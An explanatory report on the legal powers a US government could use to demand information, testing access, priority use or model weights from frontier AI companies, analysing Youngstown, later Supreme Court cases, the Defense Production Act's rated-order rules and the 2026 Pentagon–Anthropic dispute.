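# Government Powers to Compel Access to or Seize Frontier AI Models

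## What a government could demand from an AI company

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few private companies build most of them, led by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Few laws deal directly with what a government may demand of such a company, but governments have older laws written for commandeering factories, reading company records, keeping inventions secret and controlling exports. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with one of these, the Defense Production Act, a 1950 US statute for directing private industry in the national defence. In June the Commerce Department used its export powers to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

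How far any of these laws reaches depends on what the government asks for. Answering a questionnaire takes some staff time, while handing over the model could put a company out of business.

### What there is to hand over

The central asset is the model's weights, which are stored as a file of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes a modern AI model as a network of connected nodes, in which each weight is the strength of one connection. Developers train the network by feeding it enormous amounts of data and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In the second stage, post-training, developers shape how the model behaves, including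 which requests it refuses. Anyone with access to the finished weights can copy them like any other file.

Running a model's weights requires code and servers full of chips, and the product customers use contains more than the model. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface and web access, and such products may also have filters that block harmful requests or answers. A limit on what customers may do can be in the contract, in a filter around the model, or in the weights. Removing a limit from the contract may take a lawyer, removing a filter may take an engineer, and removing a limit from the weights may take a whole research team.

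A government could also demand help from the company's staff, who hold some of the know-how behind its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes this know-how from the weights. A company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Anyone who obtains the weights can run and modify the model at once. The know-how would also let them build later models, given enough chips, data and engineers. The study is about theft, but the distinction also applies to a government acting lawfully. If it took only the weights, it could use the current model but would not gain the know-how to build the next one.

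The value of a model obtained under compulsion depends partly on how quickly it becomes outdated. The pseudonymous essayist jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier company, guesses in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that such a model would fall behind the best closed models within a quarter. jhallard also argues that no order can make a researcher stay or try hard. The essay is a thought experiment, not evidence, and jhallard concedes that the companies are automating their own research, which would make them less dependent on staff who can leave.

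### Using a model, testing it and holding it

Most customers use a model through an application programming interface (API), without having a copy of its weights. Their software sends requests over the network to the company's servers, which run the model and return the answers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do, which includes monitoring use, limiting its rate, revoking access, updating the safeguards and withdrawing the model altogether. The developer can do none of this to a copy of the weights that someone else holds, and the holder can remove the safety mechanisms without the developer's knowledge. The paper's argument is about publishing weights for anyone to download. A single copy held securely by a government is much less likely to spread, but the developer would have no more control over it than over a published copy.

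Evaluation access, which lets a government or an outside expert test what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, lies somewhere between the two. It comes in depths, which Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort into three:

- With black-box access, testers send queries and read the outputs, sometimes along with the model's written-out reasoning.
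- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next fragment of text, and may let testers train the model further on their own data.
- White-box access opens the internal computations in full.

Depth of access matters because queries alone cannot cover everything a user might type, so a black-box test can miss a dangerous ability. Deeper access also carries risks. A tester may be able to work out the model's size and design from its output probabilities, and white-box access might even allow someone to reconstruct some of the weights. Charnock and colleagues think companies can reduce these risks by offering much of the deeper access through a special API, so that the weights never leave the company's servers, or by having testers work on the premises. If that is right, a government that says it needs its own copy of the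 weights to test a model should explain why these arrangements are not enough. Testers do have to trust the company to serve them the right version, though, and the version they test may differ from the one the company finally releases.

### Why governments ask and companies refuse

The military interest is easiest to see in computer security. Claude Mythos Preview, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. A state can use such a model to attack or to repair its own networks. If it doesn't have one, it will at least want the model tested, to learn what it can do, and kept from hostile governments.

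Companies have several reasons to resist such demands. Detailed disclosures can reveal trade secrets, such as how a company divides its computing power or when it has started training something new. Each additional copy of the weights gives thieves another target, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. This should concern the government too, since demanding the weights undermines its own aim of keeping them from rivals. Companies also want to keep the limits they set on use. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to a small group of partners under terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work. If a buyer can override such terms, the company loses some control over what its product is used for.

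### The five demands

Five demands, from the mildest to the most severe, serve as the measure for every power discussed below.

1. Information. The company must answer questions or hand over documents and test results. California already requires this in a modest form. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point to the state's law SB 53, under which developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their models in-house and submit quarterly summaries.
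2. Evaluation access. The company must let officials or outside experts test the model. The closest American example is voluntary: in *Executive Order 14409* (2026) President Trump told agencies to design a framework through which developers can give the government access to models with advanced cyber abilities, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.
3. Priority use on ordinary terms. The company must sell to the government and serve it first, under its usual conditions. During the COVID-19 pandemic US agencies used the Defense Production Act in this way to get masks and ventilators on a government timetable. For an AI company, it could mean putting a defence agency's requests ahead of everyone else's when the servers are full.
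4. Use on changed terms, or a retrained model. The Pentagon's February threat belongs here, because its aim was to make Anthropic change its terms of service. An order to retrain the model until it stops refusing certain tasks would go a step further.
5. A copy of the weights, or control of the facilities. A bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators request code, data and weights, according to Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Control of the facilities would mean officials running the company's data centre.

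The demands are ordered by how much control the company loses, not by legal difficulty. Under the bill just mentioned, the most severe demand would come as a request from a regulator, much as a demand for paperwork does. The fourth demand may require work from the company that the fifth does not. Officials can copy a file without the staff's help, but they need the company's engineers to retrain a model.

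A company ordered to retrain a model may already have something close to the version the government wants. Kwon and Casper report that frontier companies often use "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, built to comply with any request, and Anthropic mentions such a version of Mythos Preview. That possibility weakens the company's argument in jhallard's scenario that nobody can compel it to supply a product that does not exist. A helpful-only model would still be a crude substitute for a government that wanted only two or three refusals removed.

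### Four kinds of legal power

A government can meet these demands with four different kinds of power, and they match the demands only loosely.

A power to compel performance lets the state make a company do something, usually fill an order. It suits priority use well, but it is much less clear whether it could force a company to change its terms or retrain a model. A power to take property lets the state take a thing, or the use of it, normally for payment. Lawyers call this requisition when the state takes goods or premises for its own needs. It is the natural way to obtain a data centre, but a less obvious way to obtain a file, because the owner still has the file after the state copies it.

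Governments can use their powers to obtain information to demand records and answers. These powers are harder to apply to testing, because a subpoena for documents covers what a company already has, while a test produces new results. Finally, a government can forbid disclosure or sale, for example by putting a secrecy order on a patent application or by requiring a licence for exports. Such a prohibition does not require the company to hand anything over, but it gives the government leverage, since a company that cannot sell its best product has a strong reason to negotiate over the government's other demands.

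### Where a power comes from

In the United States, these powers can come from statutes, regulations or executive orders. A statute is a law passed by Congress, and only the Constitution ranks above it. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency makes under authority from a statute. An executive order is a written directive from the President. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that no statute gives the President a general power to issue such orders and that their legal effect depends on the authority behind them. An order can have the force of law when it is based on a statute or on the President's own constitutional powers. Congress can override an order based on a statute by passing a new law, but it cannot directly revoke one based on powers that the Constitution gives to the President alone, according to the National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional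 Powers to Issue Executive Orders*.

Under the Defense Production Act, a demand for information from AI companies rests on several layers of legal authority. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal survey that predates the changes of 2025, traces one example. In section 705, Congress authorised the President to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A President then delegated that authority to the Commerce Department by executive order. In 2023, President Biden used another order, Executive Order 14110, to tell the department to make AI developers report on their training runs, the security of their weights and the results of their safety tests. Both orders depended on the statute for the power to compel those reports. By contrast, AI companies can legally ignore the invitation in Executive Order 14409. President Trump cited no particular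 statute in that order, only the Constitution and the laws in general, and expressly ruled out reading its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing.

Courts can overturn any of these actions. According to the Federal Judicial Center, judges may strike down an executive order because the President lacked the authority to issue it or because its content is unconstitutional, and some challengers instead contest a regulation made under the order. Courts usually intervene by issuing an injunction, which orders someone to do something or, more often, to stop doing it. A preliminary injunction lasts only until the court has heard the full case. But AI models become outdated so quickly that this provisional ruling may decide the practical outcome well before any final judgment.

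### Models that only their makers use

Many rules take effect when a company releases a product, but frontier models are in use before then. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and published the system card on 7 April, six weeks later. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that in early 2026 the undisclosed models inside top companies were about two months ahead of the public ones. The delay is partly due to the weeks it takes to train a new model to refuse harmful requests and to make it cheap enough to sell. But the companies also have a use for the models in the meantime, especially in building the next ones.

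These in-house versions tend to have fewer safeguards and wider permissions. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that can read a company's private code and launch training runs, which chatbots sold to outside customers cannot do. A government worried about theft or misuse would want to know about these versions first, but several of the available rules would miss them. The 30-day period in Executive Order 14409 is measured back from a planned release to partners. The framework is also supposed to help determine whether models "under development" qualify, but the America First Policy Institute finds it unclear whether this involves any access or testing during development. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, regulators could enforce the rules only after a company had released a system externally. According to the leaked text, the June export order named two models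 and did not mention their successors.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a similar state law, cover internal use. But Kwon and Casper object that regulators receive summaries without the underlying test data and cannot independently verify them. Officials need information to know which company to question and about what, and often only the company has it. The mildest demand, for information, is therefore more important than its place in the list suggests, because officials cannot order a company to supply or surrender a model without knowing that the model exists. The America First Policy Institute gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that has never released a model. The institute says the US government has no visibility into the company.

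## Why a US president needs a law to seize a company's property

The leading American case on presidential seizures is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills on his own authority, even though American troops fighting in Korea needed the steel. If a president tried to seize an AI model without a statute authorizing it, the lawyers on both sides would start with this case.

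### The steel seizure

In late 1951 the steelworkers' union and the steel companies could not agree on new contracts. Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal body that administered wage controls, and the union postponed its strike while the board worked. The board proposed terms in March 1952. The union accepted them but the companies did not, and the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

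A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to carry on as managers for the government. In the order, Truman cited no specific statute, only the Constitution, the laws in general and his position as commander in chief. He reported to Congress the next morning and wrote again on 21 April that it could reject the seizure, but Congress took no action either way.

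The companies obeyed under protest and sued. In a first ruling on 9 April, one day after the order, Judge Alexander Holtzoff (1952) left the mills under government control. The case then went to Judge David Pine. According to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the government's lawyer told the court that the seizure rested on the President's inherent executive powers and not on any statute. Pine rejected that claim and issued a preliminary injunction on 30 April. The court of appeals suspended it the same day.

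The Supreme Court's *Transcript of Record* (1952) shows a request for review on 2 May and the Court's agreement the next day. The justices heard argument on 12 and 13 May and ruled on 2 June, 55 days after Truman's order. That is very fast for a constitutional case, but the government held the mills throughout.

### Black's rule and Jackson's categories

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, reasoned that a president's power to issue such an order must come from either an act of Congress or the Constitution. The government did not claim that a statute authorized the order, so it had to rely on the Constitution.

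Black held that the President's role as commander in chief did not allow him to take private property at home to stop a labour dispute from halting production. Earlier courts had allowed military commanders broad powers in a theatre of war, and Black accepted that the idea of a theatre of war could expand, but not that far. The President's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed did not justify the seizure either, because it is a duty to carry out laws that somebody else has made. Like a statute, Truman's order gave reasons, announced a policy and authorised an official to write further rules. Congress could have authorised the same seizure, but Black concluded that Truman had tried to make law himself, which only Congress may do.

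Justice Robert Jackson joined Black's opinion but also wrote his own, which became more influential. He thought how much power a president has depends on what Congress has done, and he sorted the possibilities into three groups.

1. The President acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress. His power is then at its greatest, because he has his own authority plus everything Congress can delegate. Anyone who challenges him in court faces a heavy burden.
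2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. The President must rely on his own powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may both have authority, or in which nobody is sure who has it. Jackson expected the outcome here to depend more on events than on legal theory.
3. The President acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is then at its lowest. He has only his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the same matter, and a court can uphold him only by holding that Congress has no say in it.

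Jackson put the steel seizure in the third group. It did not belong in the first because the government had conceded that Congress had not authorised it, or in the second because Congress had already passed laws on seizing private property.

### What Congress had already decided

Congress had considered this remedy five years earlier. While it was drafting the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a labour law, a member of the House proposed an amendment to let the President seize plants to prevent dangerous strikes. The House rejected it by more than three to one. Under the Act as passed, the President could ask a court to delay a strike for up to 80 days, after which he had to report to Congress. Justice Felix Frankfurter treated the House vote as equivalent to a written prohibition. In his view, Congress had told the President to ask for the power to seize an industry if he ever needed it.

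Truman also had seizure statutes that he had not used. Under the Selective Service Act of 1948, he could place a compulsory order for military goods with a plant and take the plant over if it failed to deliver. Under the Defense Production Act as it then stood, he could have property condemned, a formal legal process in which the government acquires the property and pays for it. His lawyers admitted that he had not met the conditions of either law, and they called condemnation too cumbersome for the crisis. Frankfurter counted at least 16 times since 1916 that Congress had granted a power of seizure, always with limits. Congress would have had little reason to set those limits if presidents already had an unlimited power to seize property.

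The lawful route could have been quick. Justice Tom Clark cited the example of the Federal Enameling & Stamping Company of Pennsylvania, which received a compulsory order on 13 September 1918. The government seized its plant the same day. Some seizure statutes are still in force, and they have their own conditions.

Several of the justices who voted against Truman were less absolute than Black. Clark declined to join Black's opinion because he believed a president has extensive authority in a grave emergency if Congress has set no procedure for it. Justice Harold Burton did not decide whether a president could seize property in the face of an imminent invasion or threatened attack. Frankfurter did not rule out a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. A president facing an actual attack might therefore win votes that Truman did not.

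### The dissent

Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for himself and two colleagues, thought the majority had ignored the facts. The Secretary of Defense had sworn that a stoppage would quickly cut the production of weapons and ammunition, and the companies had offered nothing to contradict him. Congress had voted $130 billion for defence and military aid since the Korean war began, and had also passed price controls. A strike would have wrecked the military programme, and averting one by allowing a large rise in steel prices would have damaged the price controls. In Vinson's view, Truman was carrying out the laws of Congress and had taken the mills only to keep both programmes going until Congress could decide.

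Some history also supported Vinson. Lincoln had seized railway and telegraph lines without a statute, and Congress later confirmed his power to do so. Franklin Roosevelt had seized an aircraft plant in June 1941. Robert Jackson, who had defended that seizure as Attorney General, now replied that the cases were very different. The aircraft company had binding contracts to supply the government, a statute already allowed the seizure of plants that refused government orders, and the owners had virtually consented. Frankfurter found only three past seizures comparable to Truman's, all from the second half of 1941, and did not think they amounted to an established practice.

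The dissent's strongest argument is that Congress let Truman continue after he had twice told it about the seizure and promised to abide by its decision. If silence counts as permission, he should have won. The majority answered that Congress had already decided the question in 1947 and did not have to decide it again every time a president disagreed. That answer seems right, but without the 1947 vote the case would have been much closer.

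### When silence counts as approval

Congress's silence did help the President in the next major case, *Dames & Moore v. Regan*. In November 1979, militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. To carry out an agreement with Iran, the President cancelled the legal holds that creditors had obtained on Iranian assets in the United States, ordered the transfer of those assets to Iran, and suspended claims against Iran that could go to an international tribunal instead. Justice William Rehnquist (1981) wrote the opinion upholding all three actions.

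The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on foreign threats, authorised the first two steps. Rehnquist conceded that neither IEEPA nor the Hostage Act, an older law, authorised the third, the suspension of claims. On a strict reading of Black's opinion, the suspension should have been unlawful. The U.S. Supreme Court instead upheld it based on the "general tenor" of what Congress had passed in the area. Rehnquist reasoned that Congress cannot foresee everything a president may need to do, so its failure to grant a specific power does not imply disapproval, especially in foreign policy and national security. The official summary of the holdings gives a second ground, that Congress had long accepted presidents' settlement of claims of this kind.

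This makes Jackson's test easier for a president to pass. Its outcome is also harder to predict, because statutes on related subjects can now support either side. In 1952 the justices treated the seizure laws as limits that Truman had exceeded, but in 1981 they treated IEEPA and the Hostage Act as signs that Congress wanted the president to have room to act. Lawyers in a new case will argue about whether the related statutes restrict the president or support the action.

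The 1981 decision has limited reach as a precedent. Rehnquist said repeatedly that he was deciding only the dispute before him. A memo in John Roberts's files from his time as a White House lawyer, now at the Reagan Library, places the decision in the uncertain area of Jackson's framework where the President and Congress share authority. In February 2026 Roberts, by then Chief Justice, called the decision "exceedingly narrow" in an opinion that five other justices joined on that point.

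### When the President does cite a statute

That opinion was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), on tariffs. Unlike Truman, who had claimed a power without a statute, President Trump relied on a statute, and the dispute was about whether it meant what he said it did. He was claiming that his action belonged in Jackson's first group.

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authority from Congress when a president or an agency claims a power of vast economic or political importance, and they will not find that authority in a vague phrase. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that a power to ensure safe working conditions did not extend to a vaccine mandate for 84 million people. In 2023 it held that a power to "waive or modify" the rules of student aid did not let the government cancel $430 billion of student debt. Judges applying the doctrine consider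 how large the claimed power is, whether anyone has used the statute that way before, and how Congress usually grants such powers.

IEEPA lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property once he has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat. Trump relied on those two words to impose tariffs of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, and the total rate on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145%. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorise any tariffs.

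All six justices in the majority joined the part of Roberts's opinion that relies on the wording of the statute. The statute lists nine verbs, none of which refers to tariffs or duties, and the government could not name any other law in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined Roberts in applying the major questions doctrine. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues thought the ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The doctrine therefore had three votes in this case, but it remains law because majorities applied it in earlier ones.

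Gorsuch teased Kagan's group for using the doctrine under another name, and pointed out that they had read broad statutes generously in the earlier cases, when agencies wanted to cancel debts or require vaccines. If a company fought a new use of an old law, three justices would demand clear authority if they thought the power was major, but Kagan's group might read a different statute much more favourably to the government.

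Roberts rejected the government's argument that because IEEPA lets the President compel or prohibit transactions outright, it must also allow the milder step of taxing them. All six justices agreed that a tariff is a different kind of power, not a smaller amount of the same one. An official might similarly argue that a power to take over an AI company's data centre includes the "lesser" power to copy the files in it. That argument might do better than the tariff argument, since copying is closer to seizing than taxing is to prohibiting, but the official could not assume that the greater power includes the lesser.

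Roberts also refused to exempt emergencies or foreign affairs from the major questions doctrine, though he spoke for only three justices on this point. He wrote that Congress alone has the power to impose tariffs in peacetime, but left open whether the same is true of other powers that touch on foreign affairs. Government lawyers would argue that national defence is different because the President has military powers of his own, and that an order about one company's model is too small to be a major question. The second argument has some force, because a licensing scheme for the whole industry would look much more like the student debt case than even an unprecedented order to a single company would.

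### An order to copy the weights

Suppose the President orders agents to enter a company's data centre and copy the weights of its newest model, citing only his power as commander in chief. Without a statute, the order falls outside Jackson's first group, which covers actions Congress has authorized. The major questions doctrine would not apply either, because it governs how courts read statutes. The dispute would be over whether the order belongs in the second group, where Congress has been silent, or the third, where the President acts against Congress's will.

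The government would argue for the second. Its lawyers would say that Congress has never dealt with the copying of model weights. They would add that the old seizure laws are about factories, whose owners lose the use of them, while a company whose model is copied keeps it and can go on selling it. They would cite *Dames & Moore* to argue that Congress's silence on a matter of national security does not mean disapproval, and list every statute in which Congress has told the armed forces to adopt AI or defend their networks.

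The company would argue for the third category. It would say that Congress has set out ways for the government to get what it needs from unwilling suppliers, each with its own conditions, and that the President has ignored them, as Truman did. This argument is weak in one respect, because the company can't cite a vote like the one in 1947, when Congress rejected an amendment by three to one. Congress has not passed a September 2025 bill that would have let regulators request model weights, but that proves much less than a vote to reject it would.

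Even so, the company probably has the better case. The 1981 decision relied on a long practice that Congress had accepted, and the government would have to find a comparable practice here. Three isolated seizures were not enough in *Youngstown*. Jackson also addressed the commander-in-chief argument. He would give the President the widest latitude in commanding forces against the outside world, but he denied that the military may take property without support in law merely because it is important, or even essential, to the armed forces. The order would be easier to defend during an actual attack, for example if hackers were shutting down the power grid and only this model could find the flaw they were using. Burton and Clark left open the possibility of presidential action in an emergency like that.

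Arguing that copying is not seizing would not help the government much, because Black's objection to a president making law by himself applies whether or not the owner keeps the original. The agents would also need some authority to be in the building. Clark relied on *Little v. Barreme*, an 1804 case about a ship the navy had seized on the President's instructions. The Court held unanimously there that unauthorised instructions could not make lawful what would otherwise be a plain trespass.

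### What a court can do once the file is copied

A company that shows the president had no authority to seize its property still needs a remedy. In 1952 the government argued that the steel companies did not need an injunction because they could sue for money later. Justice Black disagreed because it was doubtful whether owners could recover money for an unlawful seizure, and because the harm to a working business would be difficult or impossible to measure. An AI company could make the same arguments about its model weights. The government would reply that the company still has its model and customers and has lost only a licence fee, but an unrestricted copy of secret weights is hard to price.

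Timing is the bigger problem. The steel companies waited 22 days for an injunction, and the court of appeals suspended it within hours. They got their mills back when they won, but agents with access to a company's servers might finish copying a model in an afternoon. The company would need a court order before the copying starts, such as a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue very quickly to keep things as they are until a hearing. It can only ask for one if it knows the agents are coming. Truman announced his seizure to the whole country, but a president could classify an order to copy a model.

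Once the government has a copy of the model, a judge could order it to stop running the copy, delete it and provide a sworn list of everyone who had access. But nobody outside the government could be sure that the last copy was gone, especially from a classified network, whereas anyone could see who was running a steel mill. A judge can punish officials for lying about the deletion only after discovering the lie. Even if officials deleted every copy, they would remember what they had learned about the model, and they might have trained another model on its answers.

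An injunction would still be worth having. Agencies and contractors would hesitate to build systems on a model that a court had ordered them not to use, and the model would lose much of its value to the government during a few months' delay. But delay can also help the government. If jhallard is right that a captured model falls behind within a quarter, a government that kept its copy for 55 days during the appeals, as Truman kept the mills, would have had the model for more than half of its best period before losing the case. The company might then have only a claim for money, and in 1952 the justices were unsure whether victims of an unlawful seizure could collect.

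## Orders to supply a model under the Defense Production Act

A president who can cite a statute is in a much stronger position than Truman was. The Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950, early in the Korean War, is the obvious statute for orders to a private company. Title I of the Act lets the President require companies to accept the government's orders and fill them first, and lets him control the distribution of goods and services. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. He never issued an order, so no court has ruled on one. The dispute is still a good test of Title I, because one can consider each thing he might have demanded.

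### Priority, acceptance and allocation

The main provision is section 101 of the Act, *Priority in contracts and orders* (50 U.S.C. § 4511). Its first subsection contains three powers.

Under the Defense Production Act, the President may require a company to perform contracts that he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before any others. "For the purpose of assuring such priority", he may also require any person he finds capable of performing such a contract to accept it. Without this second power, a company could avoid the priority requirement by declining the order. Neither power covers employment contracts, so the President can't use them to make a company's engineers stay and do the work.

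The third power, allocation, lets the President decide who gets which materials, services and facilities, "upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary or appropriate for the national defence. Congress added "services" to this provision in 1991, which matters for AI because companies mostly sell their models as a service.

During the Korean War the government used allocation to divide aluminium, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. Allocation then largely fell out of use, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein discusses Baker's work in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), published the day after Hegseth's threat. Baker thought the provision's broad wording was the kind that government lawyers "sneak into legislation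 when no one is watching".

The Commerce Department revived the power in August 2026 with an order requiring American sellers of scrap tungsten and shredded lithium-ion batteries to sell all of it to buyers in the United States for one year, unless the department grants an exception (Pillsbury, 2026). It was the department's first allocation order to restrict exports. The order controls who can buy the scrap, but not how sellers make it or what buyers do with it, so it is only a partial precedent for an order setting the terms on which a company supplies an AI model.

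### When the President must find a shortage

Section 4511(b) would be a serious obstacle if it applied to every order. It requires the President to find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that the defence need cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats these findings as a requirement for any use of Title I. On that reading, Hegseth could not have used Title I until President Trump formally found that Anthropic's model Claude was scarce.

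Under subsection (b), the President needs the findings only if he uses his powers "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". An order that one company serve the Pentagon does not do this. The subsection's history supports this reading. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, Congress amended it in 1953 to keep the powers for defence production while mostly ending their use in the civilian market. Commerce's regulations also require the findings only for control of the civilian market, not for an ordinary priority order.

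Presidents have made the findings when they wanted that kind of control. Trump made them for health supplies in March 2020. The White House made them again for scrap minerals in its *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 101 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) on 30 July, five days before Commerce issued its order.

The government would come closer to needing the findings if it reserved most of the country's AI services for defence contractors, or told every AI company whom it could sell to. Its lawyers could still argue that the limit in subsection (b) doesn't cover services, because it mentions only a "material", whereas Congress wrote "materials, services, and facilities" in the next subsection, on energy. AI companies would reply that the limit makes little sense if the government can avoid it by controlling access to a product instead of the product itself. The text favours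 the government, though a court might be reluctant to let the government control an entire civilian market without the findings.

### How a rated order works

The government uses its priority power mainly through rated orders. These are contracts or orders that a company must accept and perform ahead of other work, subject to some exceptions. The rules are in 15 CFR part 700. The President has delegated his power over most industrial products and services to the Commerce Department, which lets other agencies, including the Defense Department, rate orders for approved programmes.

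An order is rated either DX or DO. DX orders take precedence over DO orders, and both take precedence over ordinary commercial work. The company has to rearrange its schedule only if it could not otherwise meet the delivery date. A valid order must include the rating and a programme code, a specific delivery date (not "as soon as possible"), an authorised signature and a statement that this is a rated order for national defence.

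A company that receives a rated order must use rated orders of its own to get what it needs from suppliers. If the Pentagon placed a rated order with Anthropic, and Anthropic needed more computing power to fill it, Anthropic would have to place rated orders with the cloud companies that rent it servers. Those companies' other customers might then have to wait too.

The basic rule is that a company must accept every rated order, and it may not charge more or impose different terms than it would for a comparable ordinary order. The regulation then makes several exceptions:

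- The company must refuse a delivery date that it cannot meet, or that would delay a rated order of equal or higher rank it has already accepted. It has to offer the earliest date it can manage. Being busy with ordinary customers is not an excuse.
- It may refuse if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
- It may refuse an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform.
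- It may refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years.

A company can use the last three exceptions only if it does not discriminate among customers. These exceptions also begin with "Unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department can withdraw them in a particular case.

A company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, and it must give reasons for a rejection. For some emergency orders, the government can shorten the deadline to 12 hours, or to six if the hazard has already occurred.

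Wilfully disobeying an order under Title I is a crime, punishable under section 103 of the Act by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is negligible for a frontier AI company, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

Section 707 also protects a company that obeys an order from liability for damages that result from complying, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If Anthropic delayed a commercial customer's service to make room for the Pentagon, the customer could not collect damages. It is less clear how far the protection would extend to harm caused by the military's use of the model. The section also does not oblige the government to pay a company's legal bills. Two manufacturers had supplied the herbicide Agent Orange under DPA contracts, and in 1996 the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse them for settling veterans' claims.

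### The February ultimatum

In its contract with Anthropic, the Pentagon originally agreed to limits on how the military could use Claude. In a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, Hegseth told the department to put standard "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. The Pentagon would then decide how to use a model, subject only to the law.

Anthropic was willing to adapt its terms, with two exceptions. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, it would not allow its model to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for developing weapons that fire without human involvement. Hegseth held that no company should dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions, or object to individual uses.

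The Pentagon also pushed hard because Claude was the only AI model in use on its classified systems. A defence official told Axios before the meeting that "we need them and we need them now". The military had used Claude, through Anthropic's partner Palantir, during the January raid in which American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Pentagon officials claimed that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's use in the raid. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this and said that the two limits had never interfered with the Pentagon's work.

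Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February and gave him until Friday evening to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either invoke the DPA or cut ties and declare the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work. Rozenshtein points out that these threats are hard to reconcile, since invoking the DPA would treat Claude as essential to national defence, while the other threat would treat Anthropic as a danger to it.

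Three days is also less time than Anthropic would have had to answer an ordinary rated order. The deadline was part of a negotiation, and Hegseth had not yet issued an order under the Act. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, expected that if Hegseth did issue one, Anthropic would comply under protest because of the criminal penalties and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order.

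Anthropic kept its two limits. After the deadline, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk but did not invoke the DPA. As Baker had observed about the Act in general, a threat to use it can be useful even if no order follows, because a company may agree to terms rather than find out what the government can do. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work.

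It was never clear exactly what Hegseth would have ordered, and whether the order would have been legal depends heavily on that. An official told Axios that the plan was to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs "without any safeguards". That could mean deleting two clauses from a contract or retraining the model. Rozenshtein thought the order was more likely to target the contract.

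### Faster access to Claude

An order for priority use of the existing service would have been the easiest to defend. The Pentagon could have placed a DO-rated order for a set amount of Claude's capacity over a set period. If its servers were full, Anthropic would have had to slow service to commercial customers or turn them away until it had met the order. The government would have paid the usual price.

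Rozenshtein considers this use of the Act well established. Agencies regularly place rated orders for defence goods, including software and IT services. President Biden's 2023 order requiring AI companies to report on their models also makes it harder to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all, though he used a different part of it.

The rules are written for deliveries on particular dates, but a model answers requests continuously. The parties could probably solve this mismatch by treating reserved server capacity as the thing delivered. Commerce could also issue a set-aside, an allocation order that requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. The Pentagon could not use a rated order to hoard, because the regulation forbids buyers to order more than they need or to demand delivery before they need it.

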